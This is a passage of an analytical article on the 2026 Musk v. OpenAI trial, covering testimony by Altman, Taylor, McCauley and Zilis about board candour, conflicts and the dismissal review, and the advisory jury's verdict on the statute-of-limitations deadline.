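Molo did establish one specific omission in Altman's 2023 Senate testimony. Altman had told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, but in court he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in the company through Y Combinator, which he used to run. His Senate statement was therefore true only of shares he held directly.

The interest may be small, and many people would use "equity" to mean their own shares. Still, the incident resembles the directors' complaints quite closely, because Altman gave an accurate answer but left out something his listeners might have wanted to know. It also lends some support to Toner's claim that he presented himself to the board as having no financial interest in OpenAI. There had been little public evidence for that claim.

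Molo also asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has invested in. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* mentions the payments company Stripe, the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman replied that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had stayed out of the decisions where appropriate.

#### His conditions for coming back

Altman testified that one of his conditions for returning to OpenAI in November 2023 was replacing the old board with a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". This partly supports Toner's claim that employees expected him to return with a board of his choosing. He didn't get everything he asked for, because D'Angelo stayed. A chief executive can also sensibly refuse to return to a board that has just dismissed him without an explanation. But the old board's complaint was that he resisted oversight, and he was now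 setting terms for the directors who would oversee him.

### What Taylor said, and what McCauley said about him

Taylor was OpenAI's first witness, testifying on 11 and 12 May. He discussed the company's finances, its recent restructuring, and a takeover bid that Musk led in February 2025. He said the bid surprised him because Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

The Verge reported nothing from Altman about his dismissal or the outside review. The judge had already excluded most evidence about the review, so this doesn't necessarily mean he was evasive. But it does mean that Taylor's main reply to Toner and McCauley has never been tested under cross-examination. Taylor's reply was that WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and found that safety concerns were not behind it.

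McCauley testified that she had doubted Taylor could make "disinterested decisions" about Altman, who had proposed him for the board months before the dismissal. D'Angelo interviewed Taylor at that time, and McCauley recalled, with some hesitation, that Taylor himself brought up that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him.

If McCauley remembers correctly, Taylor was, to his credit, open about the problem. But he then became one of the two people who oversaw the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. McCauley's evidence is a better reason to question the committee's independence than anything known in 2024. However, she was relying on D'Angelo's report of the interview, and D'Angelo later accepted Taylor as chair.

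Zilis mentioned the review briefly. She testified that her biggest worry was that the firm OpenAI had hired didn't tell the public what had really happened.

### The verdict

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case.

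The jurors had to consider whether the harm Musk complained of had occurred before certain dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for their finding on the deadline and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form and never reached Musk's allegations.

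OpenAI won completely, but Altman can't fairly claim that the jury found him honest. Jurors could have returned the same verdict whether they believed everything he said or thought he had repeatedly lied to his board. Almost everything that Toner and McCauley described happened after the latest of the deadlines, so it could hardly have affected the verdict.

A victory for Musk also wouldn't have settled whether Altman had been candid with the board. To win, Musk had to show that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable purpose or enriched themselves unjustly, and neither claim depended on whether Altman had kept his directors informed.

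Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and complained that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No appeals court appears to have ruled yet. To revive the case, Musk would first have to overcome the finding on the deadline. Altman might then testify again at a new trial, where a lawyer could ask him about the GPT-4 approvals.
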